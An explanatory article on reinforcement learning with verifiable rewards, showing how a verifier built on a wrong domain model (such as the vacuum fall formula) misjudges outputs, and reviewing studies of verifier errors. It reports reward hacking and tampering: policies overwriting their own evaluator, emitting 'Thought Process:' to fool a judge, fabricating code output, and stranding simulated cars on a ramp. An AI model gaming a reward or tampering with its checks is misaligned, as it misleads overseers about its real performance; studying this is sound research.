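# Training AI systems against a verifier whose model of the domain is wrong

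## How a policy is trained against a verifier

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called the verifier provides the score by checking each output and accepting or rejecting it. Developers use RLVR mainly to train language models in mathematics and programming, where outputs are easy to check automatically, and they are extending it to medicine, the sciences and other fields.

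Many verifiers rely on a description of their domain. A physics engine contains equations of motion, for example, and a program that checks tax returns contains somebody's reading of the tax code. A verifier can run exactly as its programmers intended and still return wrong verdicts because its description does not fit the domain. The AI system learns from those verdicts the same way it learns from right ones, since the training procedure receives only the verdict.

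### The training loop

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore assigns a probability to every possible output for a given task. Researchers call this rule the policy and write it π_θ(y | x), the probability of output y on task x. Here θ stands for the values of the network's parameters, the only numbers that training changes.

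The verifier takes the task and the output and returns a reward R(x, y), usually 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write the quantity that training maximizes as

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)],

the average reward over tasks from the training set and outputs from the policy. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is simply the probability that the verifier accepts an output.

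One round of training runs as follows.

1. The software picks a batch of tasks. In the experiments of Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, these were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.
2. The policy produces several outputs for each task. Because the software draws tokens at random, the outputs differ: one may end in the right answer, 79.637, and the others in various wrong ones.
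3. The verifier checks each output and returns its reward.
4. The training algorithm adjusts θ so that the accepted outputs become more probable and the rejected ones less probable.
5. The next round starts from the changed policy.

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero in this way. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the run lasted 10,400 updates, each using 16 outputs for each of 32 questions. That is about 5.3 million outputs, far more than people could check by hand. Because the policy is trained on its own outputs, it gets no reward for a good output it never produces and many chances at reward for an output it produces often.

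### Comparing outputs within a group

A raw reward of 1 is hard to interpret without knowing how often the policy succeeds on that task. If the policy solves it nine times in ten, one more success adds little; if it solves it once in fifty, the success is worth reinforcing strongly. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, and researchers call the adjusted reward the advantage. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second neural network of about the same size as the policy to predict the baseline. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, did away with that network. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of outputs for the same task and uses the group's own average reward as the baseline. The advantage of output i is

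A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where r_i is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over the rewards in the group.

Suppose the policy writes four outputs and the verifier accepts one of them. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The accepted output therefore receives 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each rejected output receives −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. This standard deviation uses the convention in *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), which divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by the number of outputs. Dividing by one less than that number would give advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.

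Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the general form of the advantage. If the verifier accepts a share p of the group, an accepted output has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a rejected one −√(p/(1 − p)). *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives advantages of the same size with rewards of +1 and −1, so the choice of reward values makes no difference. An accepted output moves the policy further when acceptances are rare, even if the verifier was wrong to accept it. One accepted output among sixteen has an advantage of 3.87, more than twice that of one among four.

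For each output, the algorithm computes the change in θ that would raise that output's probability and multiplies it by the advantage. It then adds up the results to get the update. Two restraints keep the steps small, and neither uses information about whether an output is right. Clipping removes the incentive to change an output's probability by more than a set ratio in one update. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the policy close to a reference version of itself.

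If the verifier accepts all four outputs, or rejects all four, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is now the probability that the verifier accepts any one output and G is the size of the group. For p = 0.25 and G = 4 it is 0.32. The probability is higher in real training sets, because most tasks are either very easy or very hard for a given policy. In one run that Nie and colleagues logged, with groups of four on grade-school mathematics problems, 69% of the groups gave no signal, most of them because every output failed. Accuracy on the test problems rose only slightly in that setting, from 25.5% before training to an average of 28.4% after it. With groups of eight it reached 81.7%.

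A policy trained with GRPO learns only from tasks on which the verifier scores some of its outputs higher than others. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain the decisions of an access-control system. One of their verifiers checked only whether the explanation named the right decision, allow or block. The model could already do that, so nearly every output passed, and 137 of the 150 training steps provided no training signal. The explanations still cited wrong reasons, which this verifier could not detect.

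### What verifiers consult

Verifiers differ in what they check an output against. Some contain a model of a domain, which here means a physical, logical, legal or scientific description that the check relies on.

| What the verifier consults | How the check works | Where a model of a domain comes in |
|---|---|---|
| A reference answer | Compares the final answer with a stored one | Not in the comparison, though the stored answer may come from one |
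| Unit tests | Runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones | Usually nowhere; the tests are a sample of the wanted behaviour |
| A proof checker | Checks that every step follows by the rules of a formal logic | In the formal statement that the proof has to establish |
| A simulator | Runs a design or a control program in a simulated world | In the simulator's equations and parameters |
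| Encoded rules | Applies rules written as code to the facts of a case | In the rules |
| A computed physical quantity | Calculates, for example, the energy of a molecule and compares it with a threshold | In the scientific approximation behind the calculation |

Most answer-checker errors involve notation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on verifier errors, gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal, although a program that compares strings may treat them as different. Such errors don't come from a wrong theory of the domain. But if the stored answers were computed with a simulation, every comparison depends on the simulation's assumptions.

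A proof checker such as Lean confirms by computer that a mathematician's proof establishes a particular formal statement. As Gupta and Joshi point out, it does not confirm that the statement expresses the intended problem. The formal statement is called the specification, and translating the informal problem into it is called formalization. The checker's model of the domain is in the specification, so an error in formalization can make that model wrong even when the logic is sound.

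*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the result of a game among the outcomes that a program can verify. A correct chess program cannot misdescribe chess, because the game consists entirely of its rules. Friction and tax law exist independently of any program that encodes them, so a program can run correctly and still misdescribe them. Arunkumar and colleagues measured the effect of one missing rule. Their access-control system sorts requests by ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, which combine into 124,416 possible cases. Deleting one rule from the verifier's copy changed the decision in 10.1% of the cases, and deleting another changed it in 2.3%, although the code ran correctly each time. These wrong verdicts are model errors, meaning that they result from the verifier's model of the domain rather than from chance or a programming mistake.

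The word "model" has a second use in this literature. Gupta and Joshi call a verifier "model-based" when a language model judges the output. Such a judge makes errors, which come from its training, but it has no explicit equations or rules that an engineer could read and correct.

### Right and wrong verdicts

Judging a verifier requires comparing two rewards for the same output. The verifier reward is what the program returns, and training increases it. The true reward is what a perfectly informed checker would give. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. The table shows invented figures for a policy that has written 100 outputs, 40 of them correct.

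| | Right output (true reward 1) | Wrong output (true reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (verifier reward 1) | 30 true positives | 6 false positives |
| Rejected (verifier reward 0) | 10 false negatives | 54 true negatives |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, here 6 of 60, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects, here 10 of 40, or 25%. The average verifier reward is 0.36 and the average true reward is 0.40. These averages are close even though 16 of the 100 verdicts are wrong, because the two kinds of error partly cancel.

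Training uses only the 36 acceptances. Moya and colleagues note that the objective depends on the total probability of acceptance and does not distinguish right answers from wrongly accepted ones. A policy whose 36 accepted outputs were all wrong would earn the same reward.

Both rates also depend on which outputs the verifier checks. For example, a verifier that accepts any number close enough to the right one has a higher false positive rate when the policy's errors are small than when they are large, even though the verifier itself hasn't changed. Egashira and colleagues therefore tracked both rates throughout training. They could do this because they used arithmetic problems, whose answers can be checked exactly. They note that for most tasks a perfect verifier is too expensive or technically infeasible.

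The true reward also depends on what the designer chooses to value. A right answer that rests on faulty reasoning counts as right if the designer cares only about final answers, but Gupta and Joshi point out that it is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning.

### Why these rewards seemed hard to game

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). It replaced the learned reward model of earlier methods with a function that checks mathematical answers and compliance with precise instructions. A learned reward model is a neural network that predicts which outputs people would prefer. Long training against one tends to turn up outputs that it overrates, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore did not use such networks when training on reasoning tasks. It made RLVR famous in January 2025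 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, using only rewards from fixed rules.

Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) went further in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, writing that RLVR effectively eliminates the risk: "The model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker." That may well be true, but a wrong output can earn a reward without tricking either. For example, a program can compile and pass every test but still fail on an input that no test covers. Lambert and colleagues had themselves reported that average scores across their wider set of benchmarks usually fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

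Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies in October 2026, reject the assumption that the checker is correct. In one study, an automated attacker was tested on tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and for 28.5% of them it found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. In another, a rule-based checker of mathematical answers produced no false positives but rejected 10.4% of the right answers, while a language-model judge on the same problems had a false positive rate of 33.6%. Gupta and Joshi still think it is sound to choose fixed rules because they resist hacking. They mainly conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it. The evidence is fairly narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and most of the tasks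 were mathematical.

As late as November 2026, Arunkumar and colleagues held the older view, writing that "in mathematics and code the verifier is exact" and attributing the problems to other fields. The errors that Gupta and Joshi catalogue come largely from notation, inadequate test suites and judges that approve empty or generic text. Engineers can reduce many of these errors with better parsing, more tests or a stricter judge. These repairs do not correct a wrong description of the domain in the reference answers or the checker itself if the new tests and answers come from the same description.

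## What it means for a verifier's model to be wrong

A verifier that relies on a model of its domain can confirm only that an output is right according to that model. If the model describes the domain accurately enough, the output is also right in the domain itself. Where the model and the domain differ, the output may be wrong even though the verifier accepts it.

Moya and colleagues write c(x, y) for the true reward of output y on task x. For a verifier whose code applies M faithfully, the model errors are then the set

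E = {(x, y) : R(x, y) ≠ c(x, y)}.

The set of outputs that the verifier misjudges can contain both false positives and false negatives, and it stays the same as long as the verifier does. Training changes only how often the policy produces outputs in that set. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts every correct output, leaving only false positives. This simplifies their mathematics, but a verifier with a wrong model can easily reject correct outputs.

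### A ball falling 45 metres

Suppose a verifier checks answers to the question of how long a ball takes to fall 45 metres from rest. Its model is the physics of falling in a vacuum, where

t = √(2h/g).

With h = 45 m and g = 9.81 m/s², this gives 3.03 seconds. The verifier accepts any answer within 5% of that, from 2.88 to 3.18 seconds.

A real ball falls through air. The air's drag grows with the square of the ball's speed until it balances the ball's weight, and from then on the ball falls at a constant terminal speed, v. The time to fall a height h becomes

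t = (v/g) arccosh(exp(gh/v²)),

where arccosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. The table compares a dense ball, such as a steel one about 5.5 centimetres across, with a light one whose terminal speed is a little below a tennis ball's.

| Ball | Terminal speed | Real fall time | Answers within 5% of the real time | Answers the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 m/s | 3.05 s | 2.90 to 3.20 s | 2.88 to 3.18 s |
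| Light | 20 m/s | 3.60 s | 3.42 to 3.78 s | 2.88 to 3.18 s |

For the dense ball, the verifier's verdicts are right except for answers within about 0.02 seconds of the limits. For the light ball, the two ranges do not overlap, so the verifier accepts only wrong answers and rejects every right one. A policy that accounts correctly for drag gets no reward, and a policy that answers 3.03 seconds gets full reward although it is 16% off.

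The relative error of the vacuum formula depends only on gh/v². When this quantity is below about 0.30, the real fall time is within 5% of the vacuum time and the verifier accepts it. These cases form the validity range of the verifier's model, in which the model is accurate enough for the verdicts to be right. For a 45-metre fall, the range covers balls with a terminal speed above about 39 m/s. The light ball is also within the range if the drop is 12 metres or less. A wider tolerance does not solve the problem. At 20%, the verifier would accept the light ball's true time of 3.60 seconds, but it would also accept 2.45 seconds, which is about a third too short.

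Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a very similar check in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*. They generated mechanics problems, computed the answers with the physics engine MuJoCo, and rewarded a model when its answer came within 5% of the simulated value. They chose this tolerance to allow for numerical approximation in the simulator, not for forces that the simulation leaves out. According to MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, the density of the surrounding medium is 0 unless the user changes it, which disables drag and lift, so objects in a default scene fall as they would in a vacuum.

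Prabhudesai and colleagues excluded some cases that their scenes could not represent properly, such as a block colliding with a pulley. They cut off a recording wherever a body's acceleration differed from its recent average by five standard deviations or more. This method detects failures that disturb the simulated motion, but it would not detect missing drag, which leaves the motion smooth. They also warn that supervision from a simulator may encode assumptions that fail in the real world.

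### Three forms of model error

A verifier's model can contain a false law, one that fails throughout the cases it is supposed to cover. Until the 16th century, European scholars generally assumed that a body's falling speed is proportional to its weight. A verifier built on that assumption would predict that a 10 kg ball falls ten times as fast as a 1 kg ball of the same size, and engineers could not avoid the error by choosing tasks more carefully.

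A model can also apply a good law outside the range where that law holds, as when it uses the vacuum formula for the light ball. Engineers can then either keep the formula and remove the tasks it does not suit, or replace it with the drag equation.

Lastly, a model's representation of the domain can omit something that matters, or merge cases that need different answers. Suppose the falling-ball verifier receives only the height. It then cannot distinguish the dense ball from the light one. Because the right answers for the two balls do not overlap, no single reference time could work for both. A better equation would not help unless the verifier also received the ball's terminal speed, or the size and weight from which to calculate it.

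One verifier can have several of these faults. Arunkumar and colleagues deleted a rule from an access-control verifier. This gave the verifier a false law for the requests that the rule covered, since it still received all ten features of each request. If they had instead deleted the user's role from its input, the verifier would have merged requests from users with different rights.

### Other causes of wrong verdicts

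A verifier's error is a model error if a flawless implementation of the same description, with correct data and no interference, would still return the wrong verdict. Verifiers also make mistakes for many reasons unrelated to their model of the domain.

| Cause | How it could affect the falling-ball verifier | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The code applies the vacuum formula to a light ball, exactly as its designer intended | Change the physics |
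| Random noise | A hardware fault reverses one verdict in twenty, whatever the answer | Repeat the check |
| Programming bug | The code leaves out the factor 2 and computes 2.14 s | Correct the code |
| Wrong answer key | Someone stored 3.30 s instead of 3.03 s | Correct the entry |
| Fooled learned judge | A language model approves any answer that comes with a confident derivation | Retrain or replace the judge |
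| Tampering | The policy overwrites the file that holds the reference time | Block access to the file |
| Wrong goal | The designer needed the speed at impact, but the verifier rewards the fall time | Reward the right quantity |

Egashira and colleagues define random noise as error that does not depend on the task or the output once we know whether the output is right. Its rates stay constant through training because the policy cannot trigger or avoid it. Errors that do depend on the task or the output are systematic. Model errors are systematic, since they follow from what M implies about a particular case, but many systematic errors have other origins. For example, Gupta and Joshi report an answer checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, though presumably nobody who worked on it believed those numbers were equal.

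Verifiers also err for reasons other than a wrong model of the domain. In HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 11% of the reference solutions are wrong. Language-model judges have approved a response that consisted of a single colon, and in one training run against such a judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". The fault there lies in the associations that the judge learned, not in a wrong theory of mathematics. In another run, the policy could overwrite its own evaluator, and by the end it did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the tasks. Tampering changes the function R, whereas a policy that benefits from a model error leaves the verifier unchanged.

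A wrong goal is the easiest cause to confuse with a wrong model, because in both cases everything works as designed. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies to give insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The reward measured the patient's health risk, but they argued that for a patient who struggles to pay for treatment, the true objective might be the expected cost, including hospital visits. Larger policies reduced the risk more but used so much insulin that the treatment became more expensive. The simulator may have predicted blood glucose well, but for this patient, the designers rewarded the wrong thing.

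### Borderline cases

A specification can be too weak even if every requirement in it is correct. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof checker will correctly confirm that. The specification omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. If its author meant it as a complete statement of what sorting is, this is a model error by omission. When a program passes its unit tests but fails elsewhere, the usual cause is too few tests, not a model error. A formal language's conventions, such as Lean's rule that any number divided by zero is zero, can also make a specification wrong.

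Gupta and Joshi describe a similar failure in tasks that require a model to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The verifier tested only whether the response gave each example its correct label. Policies learned to list the labels without finding a rule, and one policy did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A specification that is merely too weak still accepts every right output, so it satisfies Moya and colleagues' assumption. The falling-ball verifier violates that assumption because it also rejects true answers.

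Other cases depend on what counts as the world. If a textbook question excludes air resistance, then W is the idealized world of the question, and 3.03 seconds is right even for a feather. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' experiments, training on simulated problems raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 19.8% to 25.2% on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad. Olympiad problems usually come with idealizations of their own, although the researchers call these a real-world benchmark. The gain is good evidence that skill carries over from simulated scenes to textbook mechanics, but it does not test the simulator against measurements of moving objects.

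The same distinction applies to other descriptions of simulators. *PhysMent* (2026) treats a physics simulator as "a reliable source of ground truth", and *PhysEvolve* (2026), which trains models on simulated outcomes, describes the verifiers used in RLVR as "deterministic, ground-truth verifiers". A simulator's output is ground truth by construction for questions about the simulated scene, but treating it as ground truth about a real object requires evidence that determinism does not provide.

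*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) describes correctness as "a versioned verifier contract". This is useful for record-keeping, because changing the verifier changes which outputs training reinforces, so the paper recommends that researchers report the verifier's version and known failure modes. If this were the definition of correctness, however, a verifier's model could never be wrong, and 3.03 seconds would be the correct time for the light ball. The paper also counts verifiers' rejections of equivalent answers as failures, which requires a standard of correctness other than the verifier's verdict.

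A right answer that rests on bad physics is also a borderline case. In some of Prabhudesai and colleagues' problems, a model could treat two moving bodies as one and still get the right number. If only the number is judged, the verdict is right in both M and W, so there is no model error. They still removed these problems, about 15% of the total, because they wanted to teach sound reasoning. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 13.2% on the Olympiad problems when trained on the filtered set, compared with 7.1% when trained on the full set.

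### Earlier accounts of wrong rewards

Two older works on reinforcement learning supply much of the vocabulary for this problem, although neither is about wrong models of a domain. Pan and colleagues studied what happens when a designer trains on a proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for the true one. They sorted the ways in which a proxy can differ from the true reward into three types:

- **Misweighting:** the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance, for example by penalizing a car's acceleration too little.
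- **Ontological:** the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, for example average speed instead of average commute time.
- **Scope:** the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area, for example traffic on highways but not on local streets.

They built nine such proxies in four simulated settings and trained policies of different sizes on each. In five of the nine, the true reward fell as the policies became more capable. These five were one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones and the only scope proxy. Nine cases are too few to rank the types, but they show that some wrong rewards are harmless. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell suddenly once the policy reached a certain size. In one of these four, the policy controlled cars merging onto a highway, and the proxy was average speed. Small policies merged their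 cars normally, but large ones stopped them on the ramp and left them there, which kept the more numerous cars on the highway moving fast.

All three types concern what the reward measures. Pan and colleagues calculated the true reward in the same simulator as the proxy, so they treated the simulator's dynamics as correct. Their simulated drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving, and their epidemic follows equations fitted to data from Austin, Texas. If real drivers reacted differently to a car stopped on a ramp, both rewards would be wrong, and comparing them would not reveal the error. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) comes closer to model error by tracing bad rewards to the designer's mistaken beliefs, but it mainly considers beliefs about the AI system, not about the physics or law that a verifier encodes.

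Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, offer a more general framework. Each state s of the environment has a true reward Ṙ(s), and a corruption function C turns it into the reward that the system observes:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

C leaves the true reward unchanged where the observed reward is accurate. In the falling-ball example, let a state consist of a ball and an answer. For the light ball, C turns the true reward of 1 for "3.60 seconds" into 0, and the true reward of 0 for "3.03 seconds" into 1. A 16% error in the physics therefore reverses the reward for both answers. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the true and observed rewards are always close, but rejected the assumption because it fails in all their examples.

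"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that no learning method can do well in general without some assumption about C, the function that turns true reward into observed reward. Every policy's worst-case regret, the amount by which its true reward falls short of the best possible, is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with one in which good and bad states are swapped, and chooses the corruption so that both worlds produce identical observations. A policy must behave the same way in both, so it loses in one world whatever it gains in the other.

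The framework covers software bugs, faulty sensors, misjudgements by an evaluating program and systems that seize control of their own reward. Everitt and colleagues can treat these together because, in their basic framework, "the source of the corruption is unimportant". When a verifier has an explicit model, however, knowing the source is valuable. An engineer who knows that the model leaves out drag can calculate that C departs from the truth where gh/v² exceeds about 0.30. The theorem shows that this kind of assumption about C is necessary, and here it comes from physics rather than from the observed rewards.

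### If every model is wrong

The statistician George Box remarked that all models are wrong but some are useful. If he was right, every verifier's model of its domain is wrong, and calling a particular one wrong seems to add very little information.

Model error is defined by the verifier's verdicts, which avoids this difficulty. The vacuum formula is wrong for the dense ball too, giving 3.03 seconds when the true time is 3.05, but the verifier still accepts the true time. A false description does no harm in training if the verdicts are right. Wrong verdicts matter only if they occur, so the relevant quantity is the probability that a task from the training set, together with an output from the policy, falls in the set E. If every task involves a steel ball, the verifier's mistakes about tennis balls have no effect on the policy.

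That probability can be high from the start, because the training set contains many light balls. It can also start near zero and rise during training if the task leaves the policy some choice. For example, a verifier might check designs for a timing device. Each design specifies a ball and a release height, and the ball has to land between 3.0 and 3.1 seconds after release. Among designs that pass, a lighter ball earns a higher reward. The verifier calculates the fall time with the vacuum formula. Engineers have written 1,000 designs, all with heavy metal balls. Some have a suitable height and some do not, but none is so close to a limit that drag would change the result, so the verifier is right about all 1,000.

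A policy trained against this verifier gets more reward for a plastic ball than for a metal one, and still more for foam, because the vacuum formula gives all three the same fall time. It can end up proposing a foam ball with a terminal speed of 20 m/s, released from 45 metres. The verifier calculates a fall time of 3.03 seconds and gives a higher reward than any engineer's design received. The real ball lands after 3.60 seconds, so the true reward is zero.

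*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this pattern. The paper calls a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The two rewards may differ by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. In the thought experiment, the correlation is perfect if the engineers are the base policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, a 2026 analysis of learned reward models, describes the mechanism as selection pressure towards outputs that the proxy scores highly, whether or not they are truly acceptable.

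Pan and colleagues found evidence for this in experiments. Early in training, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in nearly all their settings, including several where the policy later lost true reward by pursuing the proxy. Good agreement on familiar behaviour therefore did not guarantee that the proxy would remain reliable. But an error about unfamiliar behaviour affects training only if the policy reaches that behaviour. If the policy never proposes a ball lighter than the engineers', the flaw in the vacuum formula does no harm.

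## How a wrong verifier distorts what a policy learns

Much of the theory of verifier errors assumes that the errors are random. If they are, a verifier can be wrong quite often and training will still move the policy towards correct outputs, only more slowly. Errors that come from a wrong model of the domain are not random, so this result may not apply to them.

### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts any wrong output with probability a and rejects any right output with probability b, whatever the task and whatever the output contains. A wrong output then earns a on average, and a right one earns 1 − b. If r* is the true reward, 0 or 1, one formula covers both cases. Gupta and Joshi give it as

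expected reward = a + J r*, where J = 1 − a − b.

J is the rate at which the verifier accepts right outputs minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that guesses at random. With 10% false positives and 25% false negatives, J is 0.65, so a right output earns 0.75 on average and a wrong one 0.10. GRPO's baseline removes the constant part of this reward, which is the false positive rate, and leaves the true reward multiplied by J.

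Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to training. Let w be the probability that the policy gives a wrong output on some task. In the simplest version of their analysis, with one kind of right output and one kind of wrong output, it changes as

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, wrong outputs die out. If J is 0, nothing pushes the policy either way, and if J is below 0, wrong outputs take over. A lower positive J slows learning without changing where it ends. By their estimate, training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier.

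They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python programming problems and randomly flipping the verifier's verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
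| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is striking because a verifier only slightly worse than a coin flip destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The table is weaker evidence that noisy training eventually reaches the same performance as clean training, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind.

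J also does not capture everything about random errors. Of the two runs with J = 0.3, the one with false positives did worse. The learning equation accounts for this through σ. If the model solved every problem 12.8% of the time, the verifier with 70% false negatives would accept about 4% of its outputs, and the one with 70% false positives about 74%. J/σ would be 1.56 with false negatives and 0.68 with false positives, so learning would start about 2.3 times faster with false negatives. Other models have departed further from the theory. Gupta and Joshi describe a Qwen model that reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the verifier's verdicts were reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed, where J is still 0.4.

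### Whether more compute closes the gap

If random errors only slow learning, more training should make up for them. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on grade-school mathematics problems with two Qwen models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The study varied each error rate from 0 to 50%, and varied compute by having the policy write 8, 16 or 32 outputs per problem.

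More outputs raised accuracy, but the gap between accurate and inaccurate verifiers remained. In the curve Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted to the larger model's results, going from 8 outputs to 32 raises accuracy by about 7 percentage points, while rates of 40% for both false positives and false negatives lower it by about 18. The curve is a rough guide at best, because it also predicts that a verifier with 30% false positives trains a better policy than a perfect verifier. They ran each setting only once, with one pass through the data. They conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, but the curve's coefficients for the two kinds of error are nearly the same. Rad and colleagues found that false positives do more harm at J = 0.3.

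Compute helped more in an additional set of runs. The larger model did better with 30% errors in both directions and 64 outputs per problem than with no errors and 4 outputs. Compute can therefore offset moderate noise, but a developer with an accurate verifier could do better still with the same compute.

These results do not refute the theory, because training included a KL penalty. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, the policy settles where the penalty balances the reward. A lower J weakens the reward's effect, so the policy settles closer to where it started, and longer training at the same settings does not remove the difference.

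### Why model errors break the formula

The formula a + J r* assumes one acceptance rate for all wrong outputs and another for all right outputs. When a verifier's model of its domain is wrong, these rates vary across the domain. Inside the model's validity range, the verdicts are right, so J is 1. Outside that range, the verifier may reject right answers and accept particular wrong ones, as happens when it uses the vacuum formula for a light falling ball, and J is then negative.

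Suppose nine tasks in ten lie inside the range, where J is 1. On the rest, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts half of the policy's wrong ones, so J is −0.5. Every reward on those tasks goes to a wrong answer, even though J averages 0.85 over all tasks, which seems high enough for steady learning.

Random errors also give no lasting advantage to any particular wrong output. With a false positive rate of 10%, a wrong output earns the reward about one time in ten, so it usually earns less than a right one. But a wrong output that fits the verifier's wrong model of the domain earns the reward every time, and the false positive rate rises as the policy produces that output more often.

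Experiments with wrong reference answers show why it matters whether a verifier's errors persist. Zhu and Kang (2026) found that a model trained on truly wrong answers did 8–10% worse than one trained on clean data, and that improved versions of the training algorithm did not help. Some researchers had reported that policies learn almost as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones, but Zhu and Kang found that the supposedly wrong data in those experiments contained right answers. A reference answer computed from a wrong physical model also causes a persistent error, because the verifier compares every output for that task with the same wrong number.

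### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The most detailed evidence on systematic errors comes from Egashira and colleagues, who built errors into an otherwise exact verifier for sums of three to six decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems, with four outputs per problem. Before training, the models solved about a fifth of the problems.

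In some runs the verifier made random errors at a rate of 20% or 50%. In others it rejected right answers written in a certain format, accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, or accepted every output that contained a chosen word. They describe four possible courses of training:

- Ideal: the verifier makes practically no errors, and the true reward rises as it should.
- Delay: the true reward rises more slowly but reaches a similar level in the end.
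- Plateau: the true reward rises and then stalls well below the ideal level.
- Collapse: the true reward falls during training, sometimes almost to zero.

They then gave the trained models 500 new problems. The table shows pass@1, the share of outputs with the right answer.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
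| Random, 50% false positives | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Qwen's score fell about 3 points when the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers at random, and 21 or 85 points when it accepted every answer that contained one particular word. The run with "python" also shows that J at the start of training predicts little about the outcome. Training can end in total collapse even if the false positive rate is very low at first, which puts J close to 1.

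When the verifier accepted answers within 10%, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. From then on most groups gave no training signal, so learning plateaued. The policy had learned to give approximately correct answers, and exact ones earned no extra reward. Some of the apparent gain may not reflect better arithmetic, because the untrained Qwen model already scored 53.3% when sampled at a lower temperature, which favours the likeliest tokens.

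The two words differed in the behaviour that came with them. The policy trained on "Certainly" began its answers with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly. The policy trained on "python" wrote Python-like code and then made up the code's output. In one case it gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

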